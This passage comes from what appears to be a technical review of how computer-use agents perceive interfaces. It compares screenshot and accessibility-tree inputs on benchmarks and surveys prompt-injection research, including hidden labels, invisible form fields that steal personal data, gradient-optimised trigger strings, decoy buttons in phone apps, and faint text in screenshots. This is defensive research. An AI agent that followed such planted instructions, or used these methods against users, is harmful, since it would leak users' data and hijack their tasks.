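
The last column matters for security because a website's owner chooses the page's title and much of its address. Even an agent that its developers describe as purely visual may therefore receive text from an untrusted source.

For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI now recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the interface, and keeps the tool for individual clicks as an alternative. The model inspects screenshots before and after running its code. In the browser version, the code can use Playwright, which can also read the page's text directly, so a developer who follows this recommendation may have built an agent that takes in both screenshots and page text.

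Scores have risen quickly since Claude's 14.9% on OSWorld in October 2024. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.5 78.7%, according to R&D World (2026). Developers now also report results on OSWorld 2.0, where scores are lower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRadar lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%.

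### Why developers moved to screenshots

Shen and colleagues chose screenshots, the most uniform input across the six platforms of their OS-Omni benchmark, where accessibility trees can be incomplete or unavailable. The choice also matched a trend in the field toward agents that work from images so that they can handle many kinds of software.

In 12 of OS-Omni's tasks, an Android phone appears in a window on a desktop computer, and the agent has to move files between the two devices. A screenshot agent can operate the phone by clicking on its picture, but the desktop's accessibility tree would probably describe that window as little more than a single image.

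Gupta and colleagues give similar reasons and add that a visual agent is easier for people to follow because it works from the same screen they see. These arguments are mostly about convenience and coverage, and they don't establish that an agent performs better with a screenshot than with a good tree. MolmoWeb's 8-billion-parameter agent scored below the text-reading agent that produced much of its training data, although that agent probably used a much larger model.

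OS-Omni also tests whether agents can competently operate every interface they can read through screenshots. The first release has 300 tasks, which take people an average of 67.5 steps each, compared with 15 for OSWorld. A program judges each task by the final state of the files, records and accounts, regardless of how the screen looks. Shen and colleagues tested nine models, and the table gives the percentage of tasks completed by people and by the three strongest models.

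| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| Web | 76.9 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 81.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68.5% if each row counts equally, but the last row has only 12 tasks, while the others have 48 each. If each task counts equally, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, with 201 and 200 tasks completed.

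The differences between platforms are much larger than the differences between these models. People scored between 72.6% and 83.3% on every row, while Gemini 4 Argon ranged from 95.8% on Linux to 18.8% on iOS. All the agents worked from screenshots, so missing accessibility data can't explain the gap. The models may have had more practice on Linux, which was also used for the web tasks. Developers can copy Linux cheaply onto thousands of virtual machines, while the Apple tasks need Apple hardware. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they do point out that phones have their own conventions, such as spinning wheels for choosing a date.

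Shen and colleagues sorted the common failures into four groups. Only one group consists mainly of visual errors, in which agents clicked a neighbouring control or misread a dense document. In the other three, agents lost track of information between applications, failed to save work that looked finished, or mishandled pop-up dialogs or slow loading. In the benchmark's mock bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice.

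### What a screenshot leaves out and adds

A screenshot may not show that a document has unsaved changes. The document can look complete on the screen while the file on disk is still the old version. A screenshot may also leave out the options inside a closed menu or the end of a long entry in a narrow text box.

A screenshot also omits each element's role. In the tree, "Delivery" is marked as a link, a heading or a button, while a screenshot agent has to judge from its colour, underlining and position. A screenshot doesn't show a link's destination either, so the agent can't tell which website "Track your order" will open. Content below the visible area is also missing until the agent scrolls.

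A screenshot gives the agent the page's pictures and the visual cues that a flattened tree loses, such as the box around a customer's review or a menu covering a button. If the screenshot captures the full display, it also includes whatever other programs have drawn, such as a chat notification in the corner. Anyone who can send the user a message can therefore put words into the agent's input without touching the website. Attackers can also use text too faint for most people to notice, or pixel changes that people can't see at all.

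Resizing a screenshot affects which of this content the model can use. Shrinking a large screenshot can make a tiny malicious instruction unreadable, but it can also make the small print unreadable where it says that the kettle comes with a monthly subscription. Gupta and colleagues report that MolmoWeb sometimes misreads small text. Zooming in makes both the subscription terms and the malicious instruction readable.

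## Agents that combine screenshots with text

A screenshot agent and a text-only agent can fail on the same page for different reasons. *A11y-Compressor* describes a flight-booking task in which a privacy dialog covers the page. The agent with a screenshot recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places. The agent with the accessibility tree didn't realise that the dialog blocked the page, and tried to use the booking form behind it. An agent with both inputs could, in principle, notice the dialog in the image and press its buttons by number. Whether it does depends on how the software combines the two inputs and which one the model follows when they conflict.

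### Ways to combine the inputs

The simplest design sends the model a screenshot and the accessibility tree together at every step. Mobilerun, a framework for phone agents, does this when the developer turns on its vision setting. The developer of such an agent has to decide whether the model picks a target by element number from the tree or by coordinates on the image. The choice matters when an element appears in only one view. The wish-list heart on the kettle page appears in the screenshot but not in the tree, so a model that can act only by element number can see the heart but can't click it.

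Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced Set-of-Mark prompting in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* because GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted images, could describe a picture well but rarely gave accurate coordinates for the objects in it. Their software uses a segmentation model, a neural network that outlines objects, to divide the image into regions, then draws a number on each one. GPT-4V then answers with a number instead of a position.

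In a crowded picture, a number placed at the centre of one object can land on another object. To prevent this, the software numbers the smallest regions first. For each region, it ignores any area that a smaller region already occupies and puts the number at the point farthest from the edges of what remains. If a region is too small for its number, the software puts the number slightly to one side. Yang and colleagues also advise against numeric marks on images that are already full of numbers, which would include shopping pages with prices and ratings.

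A web agent doesn't need a segmentation model, because the browser already has each element's position. The software can copy the element numbers from the tree onto the screenshot, so that "14" in the image and "[14]" in the text refer to the same button. The agent instructions printed in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) set up this match. Other agents receive only the marked image. The marks can obscure small elements. A legible number, for example, would cover most of the 24-pixel heart.

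Some agents receive a screenshot and a list of candidate targets instead of a tree. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) treats this as the standard input of modern web agents and writes the observation as

O = (I_screen, C_cand)

I_screen is the screenshot. C_cand is a list of the elements the agent can act on, each with a label, the position and size of its box, and a short description. The model chooses a label, and the software acts on the matching element. The description can come from the element's attributes in the DOM, from nearby text, or from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into characters. A captioner describes pictures in words, and might caption the kettle's photograph "steel kettle beside a cardboard box".

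Text descriptions generated from the screenshot work even in programs with no usable accessibility tree, but they aren't independent of the screenshot. If OCR misreads a price, the model receives the wrong price as clean text, which may look more reliable than the small print in the image. An attacker can also target the captioning model instead of the agent's own model.

The last design sends one view by default and fetches the other when the agent needs it. Playwright's browser tool does this with its vision mode. *All Parameters*, the documentation for the browser-agent framework Browser Use, lists "always", "never" and "auto" as screenshot settings, and "auto" lets the model request a screenshot. This design saves tokens, but the agent has to suspect that something is missing before it will ask. If the tree has no line for the heart icon, the agent has no reason to look for it unless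 the user's task mentions a wish list.

| Design | What enters the model | How the agent picks a target | The unlabelled heart icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and tree | Image and tree | Element number or coordinates | Visible, but has no number |
| Set-of-Mark | Image with numbers on it, often with matching text | Number | Has a number only if the software detects it |
| Screenshot and parsed text | Image and a list of described boxes | Label from the list | Listed only if the software detects it, perhaps with a guessed description |
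| One view on request | Usually the tree, then a screenshot if the model asks | Element number, then coordinates | Missing until the model asks |

*Mind the Web* (2025) points out that hybrid designs are more flexible but also give attackers more channels.

### When the two views disagree

Suppose the kettle is on offer at £25 until noon, and the user wants one for under £30. The software captures the tree just before noon and the screenshot just after, when the price on the page has gone up to £35, so the model receives both prices.

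The usual design has no rule for which price the agent should use. The instructions in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* warn that some element numbers may be missing from the screenshot and tell the agent to choose elements from the tree. This partial rule helps when an element appears in only one view, but not when the two views contradict each other.

An interface's underlying structure often doesn't match what the screen shows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, cite a human review of Android screens in which 10.6% of the elements in the underlying structure had no valid counterpart on the screen. These "ghost" elements appeared on 37.4% of the screens. The researchers themselves collected 225 elements on 38 live websites where the element's text in the DOM differed from the text on display.

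To find out which view models follow, they took real screenshots of web pages and changed one piece of text in the accompanying DOM. In one example, a highlighted control reads "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the DOM. The model had to choose between the two answers. The researchers also asked the same question with the screenshot alone, which allowed them to separate misreading the image from ignoring it. Their main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), counts only the cases that the model got right from the image:

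PFG = (cases right from the image alone, but wrong in favour of the DOM with both) / (all cases right from the image alone)

Across 120 web examples, the seven models that could read images answered correctly from the screenshot alone 85% to 93% of the time. When they also received conflicting text, they changed between 30% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 75% (InternVL3-8B) of those correct answers, and GPT-5.4 changed 51%. Two people who were shown similar material followed the conflicting text only 3% of the time.

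The models seem to have copied a single value from the DOM. Erasing just the conflicting words from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representation of its input made it return to the answer on the screen in 63% of the cases where it had followed the DOM. Erasing the same amount of random text did so in 3%.

Naturally occurring conflicts gave more varied results. When an accessibility label or tooltip described a control in different words from the visible text, the four open models nearly always reported the visible text. When the DOM contained an outdated value of the same item, as with the kettle's price, they followed the DOM in 38% to 88% of cases. These rates are rough because they come from only 42 outdated values on 11 sites. The evidence on ghost elements is firmer. Two people confirmed that 114 elements were absent from the screen, yet three of the models reported them as visible in 75%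 to 99% of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in only 19%, but it followed outdated web text 76% of the time.

The way an agent picks its target has an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same conflicts and changed only the format of its answer. It followed the false text in 11% of cases when it answered with coordinates, 64% with an element identifier, 90% with a position in the list and 98% with a text label. But when it answered with coordinates, the model missed the target 43% of the time even when the screenshot and text agreed. When an element existed only in the text, the model still gave coordinates to click in 84% of cases.

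Telling the model in one sentence that the screenshot is authoritative cut GPT-5.4's gap from 51% to 5% when it only had to report what was on the page. The same instruction barely helped open models that had to click. They still chose the falsely labelled element in 92% to 97% of cases, probably because they could choose only from the list that contained the false text. *Tactile* goes beyond the usual design and proposes having software check the tree against the image.

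One mistake of this kind can make a whole task fail. In browser tasks of up to six clicks, three open models succeeded 77% to 86% of the time when the screenshot and text agreed. The researchers then falsified the text at the first step only. When a model acted on the false text, it failed 97% to 100% of the tasks that needed at least two steps, because the wrong click had already changed the page.

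These experiments define the screen as correct. That suits cases where the text is outdated, but not cases where the screenshot is older than the text or unreadable. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the target and left the DOM accurate, models that had been guessing from the image recovered the right value in 95% to 100% of cases. An agent that always relied on the image would lose this benefit. Most of the tests used open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current agents, although GPT-5.4's results suggest that the problem isn't confined to small models.

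### Performance with each input

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares inputs on 2,910 web tasks, each built around one kind of control, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. People took a median of two steps in the recorded solutions, and agents are allowed up to 20. A program checks whether the page ends up in the right state.

Six models attempted the tasks in four set-ups. The set-up called "AX-tree" also includes a screenshot, so it tests combined input rather than text alone. In this set-up and in Set-of-Mark, the agent selects elements by number. With the screenshot alone, it gives coordinates. The fourth set-up uses the separate Browser Use framework, which supplies screenshots, DOM text and a wider set of tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

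| Model | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-Mark | Screenshot alone | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |

Browser Use scores highest with every model, but Guan and colleagues warn against attributing this to richer input. Browser Use can perform up to four actions each time it calls the model, so it can take as many as 80 actions within the 20-step limit, while the other set-ups can take only 20.

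Among the other three models, adding the tree to the screenshot raised GPT-5 mini's score by 34.2 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by 2.0, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 2.3. These differences reflect two changes, because the agent receives more text and no longer has to give coordinates. Comparing screenshot plus tree with Set-of-Mark better isolates the effect of the text, because both set-ups include a screenshot and use element numbers. All six models scored higher with the tree, Qwen3-VL-235B by 22.6 points and the others by 2.5 to 4.6. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate the text, because the marks hide parts of the image.

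Set-of-Mark mainly helped models that were bad at clicking. Compared with the plain screenshot, it raised GPT-5 mini's score by 29.6 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 6.8. Guan and colleagues suggest that the marks mostly add clutter for a model that can already click accurately. This fits the technique's history, since Yang and colleagues designed it for a model that couldn't give reliable coordinates, and developers have since trained models to give them.

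The marks also seem to make small models sensitive to a website's appearance. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs, most modelled on different eras of the web, and kept the tasks the same. With Set-of-Mark, the open model Qwen3-VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the design. It completed between 19.4% and 27.5% with the accessibility tree, and almost none with plain screenshots. The study did not test a screenshot and a tree together.

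The screenshot-only scores in ComponentBench may be too low, because Guan and colleagues used OpenAI's general interface instead of its computer-use tool, and their screenshots didn't show the cursor. The software around a model can make a large difference. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 tasks in simulated hospital and insurance systems. Working from screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 49 tasks with Anthropic's own computer-use tool and only 20 with the researchers' software. Agents generally did better with trees than with screenshots, but the trees in this benchmark gave every control a clean, stable identifier, which real hospital software seldom does.

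*ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), a paper about monitoring agents for unsafe behaviour, includes a small comparison on desktop tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot alone | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| Screenshot and tree | 59.0 | 68.0 |
| Set-of-Mark | 56.4 | 56.4 |

Adding the tree made no difference to GPT-5.2's score and raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5 points, while Set-of-Mark gave both models their lowest scores. The pattern resembles the results for the stronger models in ComponentBench, but it is weak evidence on its own. The figures for combined input match those in the paper's main test, where the agents encountered malicious instructions, so the comparison probably doesn't measure ordinary performance. The paper gives no error margins for the comparison, and completion rates in the main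 test varied by 3 to 4 points between groups of tasks. Five of the six figures correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 39, the size of a small official subset of OSWorld. If that was the sample, GPT-5.2's results with Set-of-Mark and with screenshots differed by only one task.

Adding a screenshot to a tree can also make no measurable difference. In *It's a TRAP!*, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 runs on a calendar site when given only the tree and 9 of 105 when given both, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

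### How the task changes the benefit

Whether adding the tree to a screenshot helps a model can depend on the page. Guan and colleagues varied how crowded the page was around each control. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 completed 86.1% of tasks with the screenshot alone and 81.6% with the tree added. On moderately cluttered pages, it completed 72.6% with the screenshot alone and 82.3% with the tree. Averaged across models, moderate clutter lowered the completion rate by 14.3 points for screenshot agents and by only 0.2 points for agents with the tree. A crowded page has more wrong places to click, and a numbered list lets an agent choose a control without having to hit a small target.

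The kind of control matters as well. The table shows average completion rates across the six models.

| Kind of control | Screenshot and tree (%) | Set-of-Mark (%) | Screenshot alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and navigation | 96.1 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Advanced editors | 67.8 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| Drag and drop | 72.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Precise adjustment, such as sliders | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

The tree didn't help with sliders. Agents usually found the right slider but couldn't work out how far to move it, which a list of elements doesn't show. Set-of-Mark may have scored low on drag and drop because the software numbers only the elements it identifies as interactive, so an empty column where the agent should drop a card might have no number. Guan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

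A second input also takes time and tokens. Adding a screenshot to a tree increases these only a little, as Enomoto and colleagues' figures showed, but adding a tree to a screenshot can increase them much more. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) tested this in *OSWorld-Human* with Agent S2, an open-source desktop agent that used GPT-4.1 for planning. Generating the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and every prompt included its text, which they capped at 10,000 tokens. Drawing Set-of-Mark labels added no significant delay.

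They then counted the agent's steps on one task in each of nine applications. Adding the tree increased the number of steps in five and reduced it in three. In the image editor GIMP, it cut the steps from 49 to 17. In the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, it raised them from 14 to 50, the maximum allowed, but adding marks as well brought them down to 10. With only one task per application, these differences could reflect the tasks more than the applications, but they show that extra information can make an agent take more steps.

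A model that clicks badly can gain 30 points or more when a tree is added to the screenshot, while one that clicks well gains a few points at most on average and can lose points on a simple page. A builder who expects crowded pages still has a good reason to include the tree, provided that the software captures the tree and the screenshot at nearly the same moment. It is less clear how much the newest models gain, because the comparisons here stop at GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Shen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on screenshots alone.

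## Hidden text that reaches agents through the accessibility tree

The heart icon on the kettle page is visible to a shopper but missing from the accessibility tree. The opposite mismatch is more useful to an attacker, because the agent can read instructions in the tree that the shopper can't see on the page.

### Where the text sits

Element labels are part of the model's input, so anyone who writes a label controls some of what the model reads. The table lists the main places where a page can contain text that it doesn't display.

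| Carrier | Ordinary use | What a shopper sees | What an agent reading the tree receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a button | Names an icon for screen-reader users | The icon | The label |
| Description of an image | Describes a photograph for blind users | The photograph | The description |
| Label on a form field | Explains what to type | An empty box | The label |
| Fully transparent text or field | Waits to fade into view | Nothing, or a small gap | The text or field, unless a filter removes it |
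| Element's identifier in the page's code | Lets scripts find the element | Nothing | Usually nothing, though an agent reading raw HTML receives it |

All five have legitimate uses, so an agent can't treat invisible text as suspicious just because it is invisible.

People already hide instructions on real websites. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two services that scan the internet, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of those in the main web sample. Many were meant to disrupt programs that copy a site's content. About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to visitors. Most of the instructions would never reach an agent that reads the accessibility tree, because 70% of the total were in places that browsers don't display, such as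 code comments and the headers a server sends before the page. Of the instructions in ordinary page elements that were still online when the researchers checked, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The most common way to hide text was to give it nearly the same colour as its background, which doesn't remove it from the accessibility tree.

These instructions rarely worked. The researchers gave 100 of the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for summaries. The models obeyed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, and in 1.1% with either HTML or a Playwright snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the page's structure shows the model that the text was hidden. But a snapshot leaves out comments and undisplayed elements, so some instructions may never have reached the model. Attackers who tailor the text to a particular agent have succeeded much more often.

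### What a supervising user can see

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that gives a supervising user few signs that anything is wrong. The target was SeeAct, a web agent that first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, then uses the screenshot and the HTML to find the right element. On pages where the agent had to enter personal details, the researchers added an invisible form field next to the real one, with text claiming that the information belonged there. When the agent typed into the invisible field, a script sent the text to the attacker and removed the field, and the agent carried on with its task.

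SeeAct, running on GPT-4V, typed the details into the invisible field in up to 70% of steps when the field was a copy of the real one and sat just above it. When the copy was at the bottom of the page, the rate was 4%. A user watching the browser would have seen no change except perhaps an odd gap, because transparent elements still take up space unless the attacker adjusts the layout. The user might also miss the attack in a log of the agent's actions, and would probably approve a request for confirmation, since typing a name into a name field is what they asked for. VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, flagged none of the pages, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the payload being ordinary language.

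Users are more likely to notice an attack that causes a visible action, such as opening an unrelated app. Even then, they would see nothing on the page that explains why the agent did it.

In *AdvAgent* (2024, first released as *AdvWeb*), Xu, Kang and colleagues trained a language model to write the hidden text. The model learned first from wordings that had fooled the agent, then from comparisons between successful and unsuccessful ones. The text was meant to change one detail of an action, such as which company's shares the agent bought. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of steps against SeeAct with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5. The attacker needed to see only how the agent responded. Text written for GPT-4V worked on Gemini only 18% of the time. When the researchers moved successful text from accessibility labels to element identifiers, 97% still worked, although an agent that reads only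 the accessibility tree would not normally receive those identifiers.

Both studies assumed an attacker who could change the website's code, such as a dishonest developer or someone who had tampered with a software library the site used. A customer who can only post a review couldn't have carried out either attack. Both studies also measured success at a single step, on models that their developers have long since replaced.

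Models don't always follow hidden text that reaches them. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) hid simple instructions in about 140 pages and asked two models for summaries. Instructions in transparent text succeeded 10 times with one model and 9 times with the other, but they list no successes for accessibility labels or image descriptions. The pages were divided among eight hiding places, so each had only about 18 tests, which is weak evidence about which one works best.

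### Strings optimised against one model

An attacker with a copy of the agent's model can search for text that makes the model produce a particular action. Johnson, Pham and Le did this in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025). Their agent ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in BrowserGym and received each page as an accessibility tree.

The method divides the model's input into three parts: the text before the attacker's string (x_pre), the string itself (x_trig) and the text after it (x_post). The attacker chooses a target output y, such as a click on a particular advertisement, and looks for the string that makes y most likely. To find one that works for many user requests, the researchers optimised it over 25 different requests at once:

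minimise over x_trig: −Σ log p(y | x_pre,i ‖ x_trig ‖ x_post,i), summed over i = 1 to 25

Here ‖ joins pieces of text, and p is the probability that the model gives to the target output. The search uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect p, to suggest replacements for individual tokens. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best version and repeats. For a single request, the search took a few hours on average, or less than one hour with a better starting string.

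The researchers chose a different target for each of five real websites:

- On chess.com, the agent refused the task, which the site's owners might want as a defence against cheating.
- On a number-game site, it clicked a link to the site's blog.
- On a brewery-tour site, it clicked a banner advertisement.
- On the website of Norway's mission to the UN, it opened the mission's Twitter page.
- On Google Translate, it closed the tab.

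They then tested each string on 200 new requests. The lowest success rate was 83%, on the brewery-tour site. The strings failed more often when the request had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. Sometimes the model also began to explain its reasoning instead of producing the target action.

In a harder test, the researchers simulated a malicious browser extension that added the same string to copies of login pages from many sites. They optimised the string on eight pages, and the agent gave away both the username and the password on seven of them. On 11 new pages, it gave away both on three and at least one on six.

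These rates assume that the string has already reached the model. Johnson and colleagues suggest hiding it with transparent text, inside a web address or with style settings, but some style settings would also remove it from the tree. The attacker also needs the model's weights to compute the gradients. The strings failed on two other open models, although earlier research suggests that optimising against several models at once can help. A target that names an element by number would probably fail if a change to the page altered the numbering. The method is therefore a much greater threat to an agent built on a known open model than to one whose model and action format are secret.

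### Decoy controls in phone apps

Attackers can also optimise hidden text without access to the model's weights. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack by the publisher of an Android app. To fool agents that read the interface as text, the researchers added a transparent layer containing decoy buttons about 1.3 millimetres wide and changed the accessibility text of real controls, for example to make a working record button appear locked. A language model proposed wordings, and the researchers kept those that most often made an agent choose the decoy. The text did not change after that, so it had to work on requests the attacker had never seen.

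The researchers installed the altered apps on phones or emulators and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs. On the original tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phone agents, attack success rates against text-only agents ranged from 33% to 98%. Averaged over three models, the rate was 39% for DroidBot-GPT, 73% for T3A and 84% for AutoDroid. The agent's design affected these rates more than the model did. The decoys were harmless, so the rates measure misdirected clicks, not damage to users.

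More reasoning made the problem worse. When AutoDroid used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its rate on tasks the app supported rose from 43% with minimal reasoning to 79% with high reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that reasons for longer may return to the false information repeatedly and treat it as evidence. They also asked people whether they noticed anything wrong, but only with faint text meant for screenshot agents, so the study doesn't show whether a user would notice the tiny buttons.

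### Plain instructions on Android

In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) used plain-language instructions without optimising them. They tested two open-source frameworks for phone agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on Samsung phones. Both frameworks rely mainly on the accessibility tree and supplement it with screenshots. The researchers ran each one with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B.

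The researchers compared nine attack vectors, or ways of delivering a payload. In eight of them, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of a grocery list, and the payload was an instruction to open Android's settings, find the phone's build number and include it in the answer. The build number is harmless, but reporting it shows that the agent left its task to follow the attacker's instruction.

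Only one vector tested hidden text directly. A specially made app displayed ordinary content, while an extra element containing the payload existed only in the accessibility tree. The user asked the agent to summarise the app's content. For the ninth vector, the researchers added an unauthorised action to one of MobileRun's app guides, which are documents that tell the agent how to operate a particular app. This attack didn't use the interface.

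MobileRun ran in a direct mode and a reasoning mode, each with and without screenshots. In the reasoning mode, one agent plans and another acts. App guides work only in that mode, and Mobile-Use has no equivalent. Mobile-Use ran in one configuration, with screenshots. Each combination had five trials, for a total of 420. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent reported the build number or, for the app guide, carried out the attacker's action.

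| Where the payload was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80 | 25 | 80 | 0 |
| Overlay in the app being used | 75 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Overlay from another app | 50 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Hidden element in the tree | 95 | 65 | 80 | 40 |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Calendar event | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
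| Note | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Contact's details | 85 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| App guide | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Average | 82 | 54 | 75 | 15 |

In MobileRun, the hidden element worked about as well as the instruction on the web page, so hiding the text from the user does not seem to have weakened the attack. However, an attacker must control the app to add a hidden element, while some of the other vectors only require the ability to send a notification or a calendar invitation.

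Qwen resisted better than Gemma in both frameworks, and in Mobile-Use it completed the attacker's task for only two vectors, including the hidden element. These success rates leave out partial failures, but the researchers also recorded whether the agent adopted the instruction and whether it took any unauthorised action. With the hidden element in Mobile-Use, Qwen adopted the instruction and began acting on it in four of five trials, but completed the task in only two. With the calendar event, it adopted the instruction in three trials and acted on it in two, but never completed the task.

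Mobile-Use has lower average attack success rates than MobileRun, but this doesn't establish that its design is safer, because the ranking of the two frameworks depends on the model. The MobileRun configuration closest to Mobile-Use is the reasoning mode with screenshots. Over the eight attack vectors tested on both frameworks, attacks on Gemma succeeded 57.5% of the time in that configuration and 75% in Mobile-Use. For Qwen, the rates were 45% and 15%, respectively.

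### Adding a screenshot

A screenshot could in principle reveal that an instruction in the tree isn't on the screen. The next table compares MobileRun's results with and without screenshots, both averaged over all vectors and for the hidden element alone.

| Model and mode | All vectors, tree only | All vectors, tree and screenshot | Hidden element, tree only | Hidden element, tree and screenshot |
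|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, direct | 85% | 90% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 89% | 62% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen, direct | 55% | 43% | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 58% | 51% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Screenshots lowered the average in three of the four comparisons, but the hidden element succeeded in 16 of 20 trials both with and without them. Gemma's large drop in reasoning mode came from other vectors, mainly the overlay in the app being used, which fell from five successes to none, and the notification, which fell from five to two. In four of the five overlay trials with screenshots, Gemma still adopted the instruction but took no unauthorised action. The reasoning-mode averages also include the app guide, which succeeded every time and which a screenshot couldn't have exposed.

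Each trial changes a five-trial result by 20 percentage points. At 95% confidence, five successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and two in five with anything from 5% to 85%. Chance could easily explain every change except Gemma's drop across all the vectors. The researchers also varied the payloads' wording slightly between configurations, and settings pages left open from earlier trials may have made some attacks easier to finish. The results don't rule out a moderate benefit from screenshots against hidden text, but they show that screenshots don't reliably stop it.

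A small web experiment in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* also found no clear benefit from adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with both.

One likely reason is that text missing from the screenshot doesn't contradict the tree, which normally contains material the screenshot lacks, such as button labels and text further down the page. To suspect the hidden element, the model would have to work out that its text should have been visible at that moment and then notice that it wasn't. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest checking the tree against the screenshot, but they didn't test this. Models seem unlikely to make this check unprompted, since several that Zhang and colleagues tested usually reported "ghost" elements as visible.

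A screenshot may protect an agent better when the agent bases a decision on it alone. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, SeeAct never typed the user's entire request into the invisible field, because its first stage saw only an unchanged screenshot and planned to enter the usual personal detail. When the researchers made the payload faintly visible, the first stage could read it, and the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V. But the screenshot-only first stage protected SeeAct only partly. In Xu and colleagues' attack, the first stage also saw an unchanged page, yet the hidden text still changed what the agent entered, so the second stage, which read the HTML, must have overridden the plan.

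## Misleading content on the screen and changes before the click

A screenshot agent receives everything drawn on the screen, including anything an attacker has put there, but not text that exists only in the accessibility tree. The attacker's content may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be in plain view but look like an ordinary review or icon. The screen can also change while the model is processing the screenshot, so a click that matched the screenshot can land on the wrong element.

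### Text that people miss

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, described an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, put instructions in an image in faint light blue on a yellow background. When the user captured the page, Comet extracted the words and passed them to its language model without separating them from the user's question, and the model followed them using the browser's tools. Comet may have extracted the words by OCR, but its code isn't public. The post describes a demonstration and gives no success rate. The attacker needed very little access, since on the kettle page, for example, a seller who can upload a photograph could add faint lettering to it.

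Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, measured how faint such text can be. They studied five open-source frameworks in which a program on a PC operates an Android phone, using screenshots as its main or only view of the screen. The attacker is an app on the phone that the user has allowed to draw over other apps. It covers the screen with an almost transparent layer of text and lets touches pass through, so the phone seems to work normally.

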